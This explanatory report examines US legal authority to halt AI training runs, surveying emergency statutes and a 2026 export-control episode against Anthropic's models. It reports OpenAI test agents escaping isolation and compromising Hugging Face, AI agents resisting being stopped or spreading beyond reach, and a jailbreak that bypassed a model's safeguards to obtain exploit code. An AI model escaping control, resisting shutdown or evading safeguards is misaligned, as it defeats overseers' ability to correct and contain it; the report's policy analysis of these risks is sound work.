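# Government authority to halt AI training runs in an emergency

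## What halting a training run means, and who is involved

Government authority to halt an AI training run is the power of a public official to order a company to stop the computation that creates or changes an AI model. The subject includes the law behind such an order, the officials who would give it, and how they learn of a danger. The issue stopped being hypothetical in 2026. In July, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems, and in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Private companies did the stopping in both cases. In the United States, where most of the largest developers are, no statute in force names an official who may halt a training run because it is dangerous.

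### What a training run is

An advanced AI model is made up of billions of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. The most important fact about them for law is that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Training is the process of finding good values for the weights.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model text in batches and the model predicts each next piece of it. After each batch, software compares the predictions with the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of words, the model learns to predict text well and picks up grammar, facts and programming.

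Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of checks, and a grader (often another piece of software) scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This stage matters in an emergency because the model may run code and use tools, whereas in pretraining it only predicts text. It can therefore do damage during training, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

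Both stages need clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialised chips working as one machine, in a single data centre or across several. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. An AI chip of the generation common in 2024 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 100,000 such chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹, so it would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take nearly five months. Newer chips are faster, but developers tend to use the extra speed for bigger runs, so a large run probably still takes weeks to months. If an incident unfolds over hours, the run will probably still be going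 when officials hear of the problem and while they debate how to respond.

Chips fail often in clusters of this size, so developers regularly save the state of the run as a checkpoint. When a run stops for any reason, engineers can reload the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. A halt order therefore need not destroy anything. Its main effects are delay and idle machines, though these may cost a company in a close race a great deal of money. But each checkpoint is also a usable model, and an order that only stops training leaves the checkpoints in place, so whoever holds one can still run it.

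### Four things a government might stop

"Shut it down" can refer to a model's training, its release, the developer's internal use of it, or its running copies. An order against training stops the model's parameters from changing but doesn't affect models that already exist. An order against release (also called "deployment") prevents people outside the company from gaining access to a model or ends the access they have. Internal use is the company's own use of the model, including for AI research, and it can continue whether or not the model is released. Running copies are the instances of a model operating on particular machines, wherever those machines are and whoever controls them.

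OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 show that halting training is separate from withholding a model from release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its strongest models on September 25. On September 28 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newly built model, because of safety concerns. The pause had not decided whether Astra would be released, because the model already existed and OpenAI could have released it even with all training stopped. Even together, a training pause and a cancelled release would not prevent a developer's staff from using a finished model internally.

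The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, but an order to the developer may not reach copies that have left its hands. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that authorities would have to find out which physical hardware a rogue system is running on before they could switch it off. In the paper's optimistic case, the system has spread to a few data centres that are easy to locate, but in its pessimistic case, tracking the system down could be "effectively impossible."

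The four targets differ a good deal in difficulty. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with stopping dangerous machines, Perez (2026) ranks examples from easiest to hardest to stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone understands and that is generally safe to press. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can itself cause a release, so trained operators have to shut things down in order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others. AI agents are the hardest to stop, because they may be spread over many systems and can act against the attempt. Pausing a pretraining run is mechanically close to stopping the escalator, because the developer knows where the cluster is and can resume from checkpoints, whereas a fleet of agents that has escaped control belongs with the hardest cases.

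### Three kinds of emergency

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The best-known case occurred in July 2026. By Perez's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Because the agents were part of an internal test, an order that covered only training or only products would have left them running. Congress faces this question of scope in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted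 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

When someone steals a model, they copy its weights and run the copy on their own machines, so no order to the developer can recover it. A halt can still keep the next, better checkpoint from being stolen while the company repairs its security.

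The remaining kind is the discovery of a dangerous capability during training. Developers can test checkpoints as a run proceeds, and a test might show that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Halting training does the most good in this case, because it can come before the harm and before the capability grows. But the evidence for halting is also the most open to dispute, because it consists only of a test result.

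### From warning to restart

The phrase "kill switch" suggests that the hard part is building the switch. Perez disagrees, and has a grim example in the escalator. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of one in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. For more than twenty minutes riders went past him, and past the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the machine; he died ten days later. The button was there, and anyone present could have used it without asking permission. With a training run the person who sees the danger, the person who understands it, the person with the power to act and the person at the controls are probably four different people in different organisations. Something has to pass between them, and the passage has seven steps:

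1. Warning. Someone who knows of the danger tells the government. Usually this will have to be the developer, because little of a training run is visible from outside, but a victim, an employee or a data-centre operator may get there first.
2. Assessment. People with technical knowledge work out whether the report is true and how bad things could get.
3. Escalation. Officials pass the matter up to somebody who has the power to decide it.
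4. Decision. That person chooses whether to halt anything, and which of the four targets to halt.
5. Order. The government turns the choice into a binding instruction that sets out who must stop what, and for how long.
6. Execution. The developer, or the company that runs its data centres, stops the machines, and somebody checks that they have in fact stopped.
7. Restart. The government decides what it needs to see before work may resume, and lifts the order.

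Real incidents will not always follow this sequence. An official who fears that hours matter may issue a short provisional order first and finish the assessment afterwards, and a sensible developer may stop the run before being told to. Still, each step can fail separately. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found that in roughly 80 percent nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked authority, meaning that somebody had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. Cases involving robots, vehicles and autonomous software mostly lacked the technical means. These cases differ greatly from a frontier training run, so the percentages should not be applied to one, but the distinction between having the right to stop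 a system and having the ability to do so still applies.

Lawmakers pay the least attention to restarting. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

People use "escalate" both for passing a decision up to a more senior official and for making the measures more severe, as when a government goes from ordering a slowdown to ordering a shutdown. It is clearer to use "escalation" only for passing a decision up and to call the increase in severity "stepping up". Either can happen without the other. An agency head with delegated authority (power that a superior or a statute has given in advance) can step up from a slowdown to a shutdown without escalating to anyone, and officials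 can escalate a matter to the president, who then decides to do nothing.

### Who takes part

The developer is the first party involved in a halt, because its engineers run the training job and can stop it. But the developer may not own the machines. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies some of its computing power. A cloud company like this might be able to halt a run if the developer would not.

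On the government side, a handful of American bodies recur:

- The Department of Commerce administers export controls, which it used in June 2026 to cut off access to two of Anthropic's released models.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside Commerce, is the government's AI testing centre. Until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The Department of Homeland Security is the department that the AI Kill Switch Act would empower to order a shutdown.
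- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), inside Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks.
- The National Security Council brings the president together with the senior security officials, and its staff in the White House coordinates the departments.

CAISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with the developers. Even if developers comply fully, showing a model to the government before release does not stop one that is still in testing, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observed after the July breach.

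A newer body, the "Super Intelligence Force," may also turn out to matter. The White House launched it in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that a September 29 executive order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence," which explains the body's name and the "SI" in recent official titles.

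None of these bodies has a statute written for halting training runs. In early October 2026, Perez found that Congress had enacted no regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and assessment but give no one the power to order a halt. A June executive order on frontier AI does not specify who may order a halt and does not authorise mandatory licensing. There was still no such statute on December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three competing proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models, one of them still a discussion draft. An official who wanted to halt a training run this month would have to find the authority in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

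## Which US laws could support a halt today

Lawyers who study how the government might stop an AI company in an emergency discuss five bodies of federal law: the National Emergencies Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act, the export control laws and the Communications Act. The Defense Production Act comes closest to covering a training run inside the United States, but most of its powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again.

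*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, is the broadest survey of the relevant laws. It considers whether the executive branch could build a full licensing system for AI under existing statutes, and its short answer is "no." A halt is a much narrower measure, affecting one company for perhaps a few days, so the memo's answer does not settle whether existing law could support one. However, most of the gaps the memo found also apply to a halt.

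### The National Emergencies Act

Declaring a national emergency would not by itself halt a training run. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. The signing can take minutes. The declaration's only legal effect is to make available emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, and the president has to name the ones he means to use. Whether a declaration allows him to halt a domestic training run depends entirely on those statutes.

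Members of Congress cannot legally declare a national emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, but his speech changed no law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

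### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

When presidents declare an emergency, they usually invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Institute for Law & AI counts it as the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 declared emergencies. It is also the legal basis for most American economic sanctions.

IEEPA gives the president very wide powers under two conditions. He must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the country, and he may act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs, lists the actions the statute allows, including "prohibit," "direct and compel," and "block during the pendency of an investigation." The last would suit the first hours of an AI incident well, because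 it lets the president freeze property before anyone has finished working out what happened. An executive order under IEEPA can take effect when he signs it.

A training run in Texas that becomes dangerous by itself is not a foreign threat. The government might find a foreign interest in the property, since large developers have foreign investors and the law's phrase "any interest" is broad, but foreign investment doesn't make the threat foreign. If a foreign intelligence service were stealing the weights, the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 might cover the case without a new declaration. President Biden relied on that emergency in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check who their foreign customers were.

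IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials." In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked presidential orders against the video app TikTok. The Institute's memo leaves open whether sending model weights abroad is exempt. The exemption is a bigger problem for an order against releasing a model than for an order against training one, because a training run in progress has not yet given anyone any information.

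### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could require factories to fill its orders first. The president can use Title I of the act without a declared emergency, whenever he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The act defines national defense to include homeland security and emergency preparedness as well as military production, according to a Mercatus Center study. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

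Presidents have delegated their authority under Title I of the Defense Production Act to six agencies, and the Secretary of Commerce would probably sign an order covering computing. The executive order that delegates this authority also requires another official, usually the Secretary of Homeland Security in a civilian emergency, to determine in writing that the programme in question serves the national defense. Two departments therefore have to agree, but the president does not have to approve the order personally.

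Title I of the Defense Production Act offers two ways to stop a training run. One is the priorities power, which lets an agency attach a rating to a contract, obliging the supplier to do that work before any unrated work. The agency could stop a run by placing a rated order for so much of a cluster's time that no chips remained for it. The agency would have to pay for that time, and the supplier would have time to accept or reject the order, though Commerce's rules allow as little as six hours when a hazard has already occurred.

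The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities," and Commerce Department regulations describe a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item. This is probably the closest thing to a halt power in current federal law. It has a precedent from October 1942, when the War Production Board used a wartime statute with very similar wording to order nonessential gold mines to close.

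But the Board closed the mines because it wanted the miners and machinery for copper. The same Commerce regulations allow allocation only when supply falls short of defense needs, or when meeting those needs through ratings would badly disrupt the economy. Controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market also requires a finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. AI chips are certainly scarce, which would help a government lawyer make the case. In a safety emergency, though, the government would want the chips to stop running rather than to put them to another use. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and recent uses of the act have nearly all been attempts to get more of something, such as masks and vaccines during the pandemic and, in October 2026, gasoline and diesel, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the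 Defense Production Act*.

The objection that the act "is about production… not restriction" first came up over a milder measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used section 705, the act's information-gathering power, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. The Institute's memo calls the objection "legally dubious." That seems right for reporting, because section 705 covers information of nearly any kind, but the objection is much stronger against an order to shut down a cluster. Section 705 is still useful in an emergency because it would let Commerce demand test results from a developer that did not want to share them.

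The Defense Production Act is in force, but only until December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves its expiry to that date from September 30. The extension is part of a stopgap funding law, which became law on September 2 according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Congress has let the act lapse twice in the last forty years, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, first for ten months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

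The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions of the act that never expire, and two of them matter here. Section 707 shields companies from liability for obeying an order under the act, so a cloud provider that cut off a developer's job on government instructions could defend itself against a lawsuit for breach of contract. Section 708 gives competitors a defense against antitrust suits over agreements the government has approved, and the Institute suggests that developers could use it to agree on pauses. Approval requires findings and published notices, so companies could not set up such an agreement during an incident. Companies that already had one could use it even if the act's temporary provisions had lapsed.

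### Export controls

Export control law is the fastest of these tools. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technical data that leave the country, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. The bureau normally writes a rule, but to act faster it can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that specified exports now need a licence. On August 26, 2022, it sent Nvidia such a letter about certain chips bound for China and Russia, effective immediately. The letter required no presidential signature or declared emergency. In June 2026 Commerce used the same kind of letter against Anthropic's released models.

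Export controls are a weak basis for halting a training run because a company training a model for itself in its own country exports nothing. However, the regulations define "export" broadly. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count, so a letter about a model's weights might force a developer to exclude its foreign engineers from the project. That could slow a run badly, but engineers who are citizens or permanent residents could continue working on it.

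A more ambitious theory relies on a Commerce Department rule on "U.S. persons," a term that includes companies. They need a licence to "support" the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and support can be any service that they know may help. Under this theory, training a model that can explain how to make a pathogen could count as support. The rule governs conduct rather than exports, so it can apply even when nothing leaves the country. But the support must be for somebody's weapons, and a test result on a model doesn't identify anyone who is building them. Commerce would have to treat someone who might later use the model to build weapons as if they were already doing so.

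### The Communications Act and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices after proclaiming war or a national emergency. In 1951 Congress, worried that enemy bombers would navigate by American transmitters, extended the section to any device that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." Computers emit radiation in that range. According to the Institute's memo, the definition could arguably cover most data centres, but courts would probably not accept this, and any such use would be completely unprecedented.

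Another part of the section covers wired networks and applies only during a state or threat of war. Closing a data centre's network links would interrupt a run shared by several sites, but a cluster in a single building could keep computing. A 2026 Lawfare article considered whether the president could use the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or the Communications Act to force developers to submit models for vetting, and dismissed the last two "fairly easily." Those two laws are no better suited to halting a domestic run.

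The Federal Trade Commission has gone further than any other agency in making companies destroy models. In several settlements over unfair or deceptive practices, companies agreed to delete models they had built from illegally collected data. Such cases take far too long to be useful in an emergency.

### If no statute fits

Could the president simply order a halt and rely on the Constitution? The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, told his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He had no statute behind him. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential action into three categories:

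- With authorisation from Congress, express or implied, the president's power is at its greatest. He has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight." The result may depend more on events than on abstract theory.
- Against the will of Congress, express or implied, his power is "at its lowest ebb." He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and Congress cannot take it away.

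Congress has passed no statute on halting AI training, so an order to stop a wholly domestic run might be treated as a twilight case, in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The developer would argue that Congress has denied it. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. A developer could point out that Congress confined IEEPA to foreign threats, let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, and has not passed any of the bills that would create a halt power. The last argument is weak while the bills are pending, but would become much stronger if either chamber voted one down.

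The government's best reply is that the president may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. This would be a serious argument if agents from a training run were breaking into power companies, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It is a weak one if the only evidence is a bad test result, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though the country was fighting the Korean War.

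### What the tariff ruling adds

In *Learning Resources* (February 2026), its most recent ruling on how far an emergency statute can stretch, the Supreme Court held six to three that the power to "regulate … importation" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The Court reasoned that taxing is a different kind of act from regulating, and that no earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs in the half-century since it was passed.

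Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, went further. They applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts will not read a power of great economic or political importance into vague wording, and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Because only three justices supported the passage on emergencies, it is not binding law, but a government lawyer would still need to take it seriously.

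The ruling leaves some room for a halt under IEEPA, because a stop order isn't a tax and the statute's text includes the word "prohibit." But the Court described all of the statute's verbs as serving the purpose of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and a developer with no foreign dealings fits neither category.

The Defense Production Act has no such foreign limit, so the dispute would be over how major the question is. Roberts gave weight to the size of the tariffs, which the government itself valued in trillions of dollars. Delaying one company for a week would have a far smaller effect. But he also considered the breadth of the power claimed, and a reading of "allocate" that covers this run would also cover every other data centre in the country, for as long as the president likes. The government's case would be stronger if it claimed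 only the power to halt one named run for a fixed number of days, and cited the history of the allocation power going back to the gold mines. The dissenters' broader view of presidential power in foreign affairs would not help it much with a run that takes place entirely in Texas.

### Free speech and compensation

A developer would probably also raise the First Amendment. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The usual reply, which appears in the Institute's memo, is that weights are different because they control what a computer does and no human can read them. The government could also point out that a halt on training prevents nobody from publishing anything. The developer might respond that a halt still restricts expression, just as shutting off a newspaper's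 press would, even if the newspaper were free to print whatever it wanted.

The strength of a free-speech objection to a halt would depend largely on the government's reason for ordering it. Judges are far more suspicious of orders based on what a model might say, such as how to grow a pathogen, than of orders based on its behavior, such as breaking out of its test environment. In both cases, the objection is strongest against an order that blocks release and weakest against a short stop to the computation.

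The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A claim for compensation seldom stops an order, because an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards generally cannot get an injunction first. Whether the government would owe anything depends on what it does with the machines. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for a coal mine's losses after it had taken possession of the mine to prevent a strike. In 1958 the Court ruled that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed in 1942, because it had ordered the mines to stop operating but had not taken them. A halt order resembles the gold mine closures more than the coal mine seizure. If officials took over the data centre and ran it themselves, the government could owe a very large sum.

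### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who signs | Speed | Reaches a domestic run? | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President declares an emergency | President | Minutes | No, not by itself | Only unlocks other statutes |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | President | On signature | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest | A home-grown danger does not qualify |
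| Defense Production Act, Title I | National defense need | President, or Commerce after a written determination | Hours to days | Arguably | Written to direct supply; expires December 11, 2026 |
| Export controls | National security or weapons risk from an export or from "support" | Commerce | Same day | Indirectly at best | Training is not an export |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed emergency; for wired networks, war or threat of war | President | On signature | Only on a strained reading | Navigation wording; no precedent |
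| Constitution alone | Sudden attack | President | Immediate | Perhaps, during an attack | *Youngstown* |

### A dangerous result at midnight

Suppose that a developer's staff finish testing a checkpoint at midnight on a Monday in early December 2026, and find that the model can take a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company is American, the cluster is in Texas, and no foreigner has access. Staff report the result to the government. The company's executives think the test is flawed and refuse to pause. (If they agreed to pause, nobody would need a statute.)

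The Commerce Department could send an "is-informed" letter by 1 a.m. The letter is worth sending because it would make it illegal to move the model's weights abroad without a licence, but it would not stop the training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not apply because it requires a foreign threat, and there is none here. The Defense Production Act is therefore the least bad fit.

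The government would have to choose between its two Title I powers. A rated order for the whole cluster has a stronger legal basis, since agencies issue rated orders routinely, but it needs a believable purpose. Government scientists could honestly say that they need computing power to test the checkpoint, but not that they need 100,000 chips. Claiming to need them all would be risky, since in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. With an allocation order, the government could state openly that it aims to stop the run. The legal basis is weaker, however, and the government would need the Homeland Security determination and some explanation of how idling the chips meets a defense need.

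The developer would ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order within a day or so. The judge would want to know whether power to "allocate" facilities includes power to leave them idle, and whether the statute grants that power clearly enough after *Learning Resources*. The judge would also ask whether the right officials made the required findings or someone wrote them up afterwards, why a narrower measure such as locking down the checkpoint would not be enough, and what each side would lose from a wrong ruling. The government has a good answer to the last question, because the run can resume from its checkpoints and the company would lose mostly time. Few judges would want to restart the run on the first morning. If the government had no better evidence after two or three weeks, the developer would probably win.

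If the same test result came in on December 12 and Congress had not extended the act, Commerce could still send its letter but could not issue a new rated order. To halt the training run, the president would have to rely on much the same argument that Truman lost.

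## How the US government used export controls against a model in June 2026

An export-control letter is the closest the US government has come to ordering a halt. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the public version did not return until July 1. Both models were already finished, so the letter stopped no training run. But the episode is the best available guide to how a real halt might go, because officials heard of a danger in a frontier model, decided within about a day to intervene, and got what they wanted.

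### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and could let officials help choose those partners.

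The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, although critics and White House officials have since treated it as a ban on licensing. A later clause preserves any authority that a department already has by law, which includes Commerce's power over exports. The letter of June 12 therefore went against the spirit of the order more than its text.

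### From a phone call to a shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their networks. Both are the same underlying model, which is better than nearly any human at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting Fable that got past the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI hacking threatened banks. At least five other companies called senior officials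 that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

By Friday morning the matter had reached senior White House officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) names Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who met to discuss it. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof." They then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, joined the calls. The officials pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he replied that the bypass was narrow. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick also phoned Amodei, at Trump's direction, to tell him that a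 letter was coming.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. An administration official said that talks had already gone on for hours early that Friday. The White House also says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign company with Chinese ties had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had cut off that customer without any such threat. By Anthropic's account, a little over four hours passed between the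 first call and a binding order.

### How an export rule cut off American users

A rule about foreigners took the models away from Americans too, in five steps:

1. Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models to a foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, so a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle counts as Canada.
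3. Commerce treated access as release. A customer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the server, but the department counted the exchange as an export anyway.
4. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Any user might be foreign, so any answer might break the law.
5. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody.

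This was apparently intentional. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, the same official told Axios. Commerce has no statute that lets it recall a model, so it used a licence requirement that the company could meet only by recalling the model.

The third step has the weakest legal basis. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three Commerce opinions from 2009 to 2014, still on the department's website at the time, that did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China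 and Russia, whereas his letter covered all foreigners.

Commerce could respond that a rival with access to a model can copy it by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the regulations exclude a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, while Anthropic, which had far more at stake, complied and negotiated.

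The letter stopped release and part of Anthropic's internal use, since its foreign employees could not use the two models either. It did not limit training, so Anthropic could have trained a successor while it was in force. The same method would not easily stop a training run. It worked because Fable had a vast number of users whom Anthropic could not tell apart, whereas a developer knows who its own engineers are.

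### What the government had found

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He gave no facts to support this. Anthropic says officials told it about the jailbreak only verbally.

The jailbreak looks like rather weak evidence. Anthropic later described Amazon's report in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.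 Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The administration's better argument was about Mythos, the model behind Fable's safeguards. An official said that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that the government needed time to harden its own systems before such a model spread. If so, any hole in the safeguards was a reason for caution, because a bigger one might follow. But a bypass that yields only what cheap models already provide does not show that users can get at the rest of Mythos's capabilities.

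The White House may also have had a second reason. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that it acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would fit the letter's language about foreign intelligence much better than the jailbreak does.

The government has not published the assessment it relied on. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the technical evaluations had found, who had carried them out, whether Commerce had measured other models by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back, and who would decide.

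### How the restriction ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The company maintained that it had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, rejected its first fixes.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. Fable stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

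By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick credited steps that Anthropic had taken "in close coordination with the US government." It is not publicly known what standard the models had to meet, or whether the classifier would have been enough without the promises.

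### OpenAI's request and the unpublished framework

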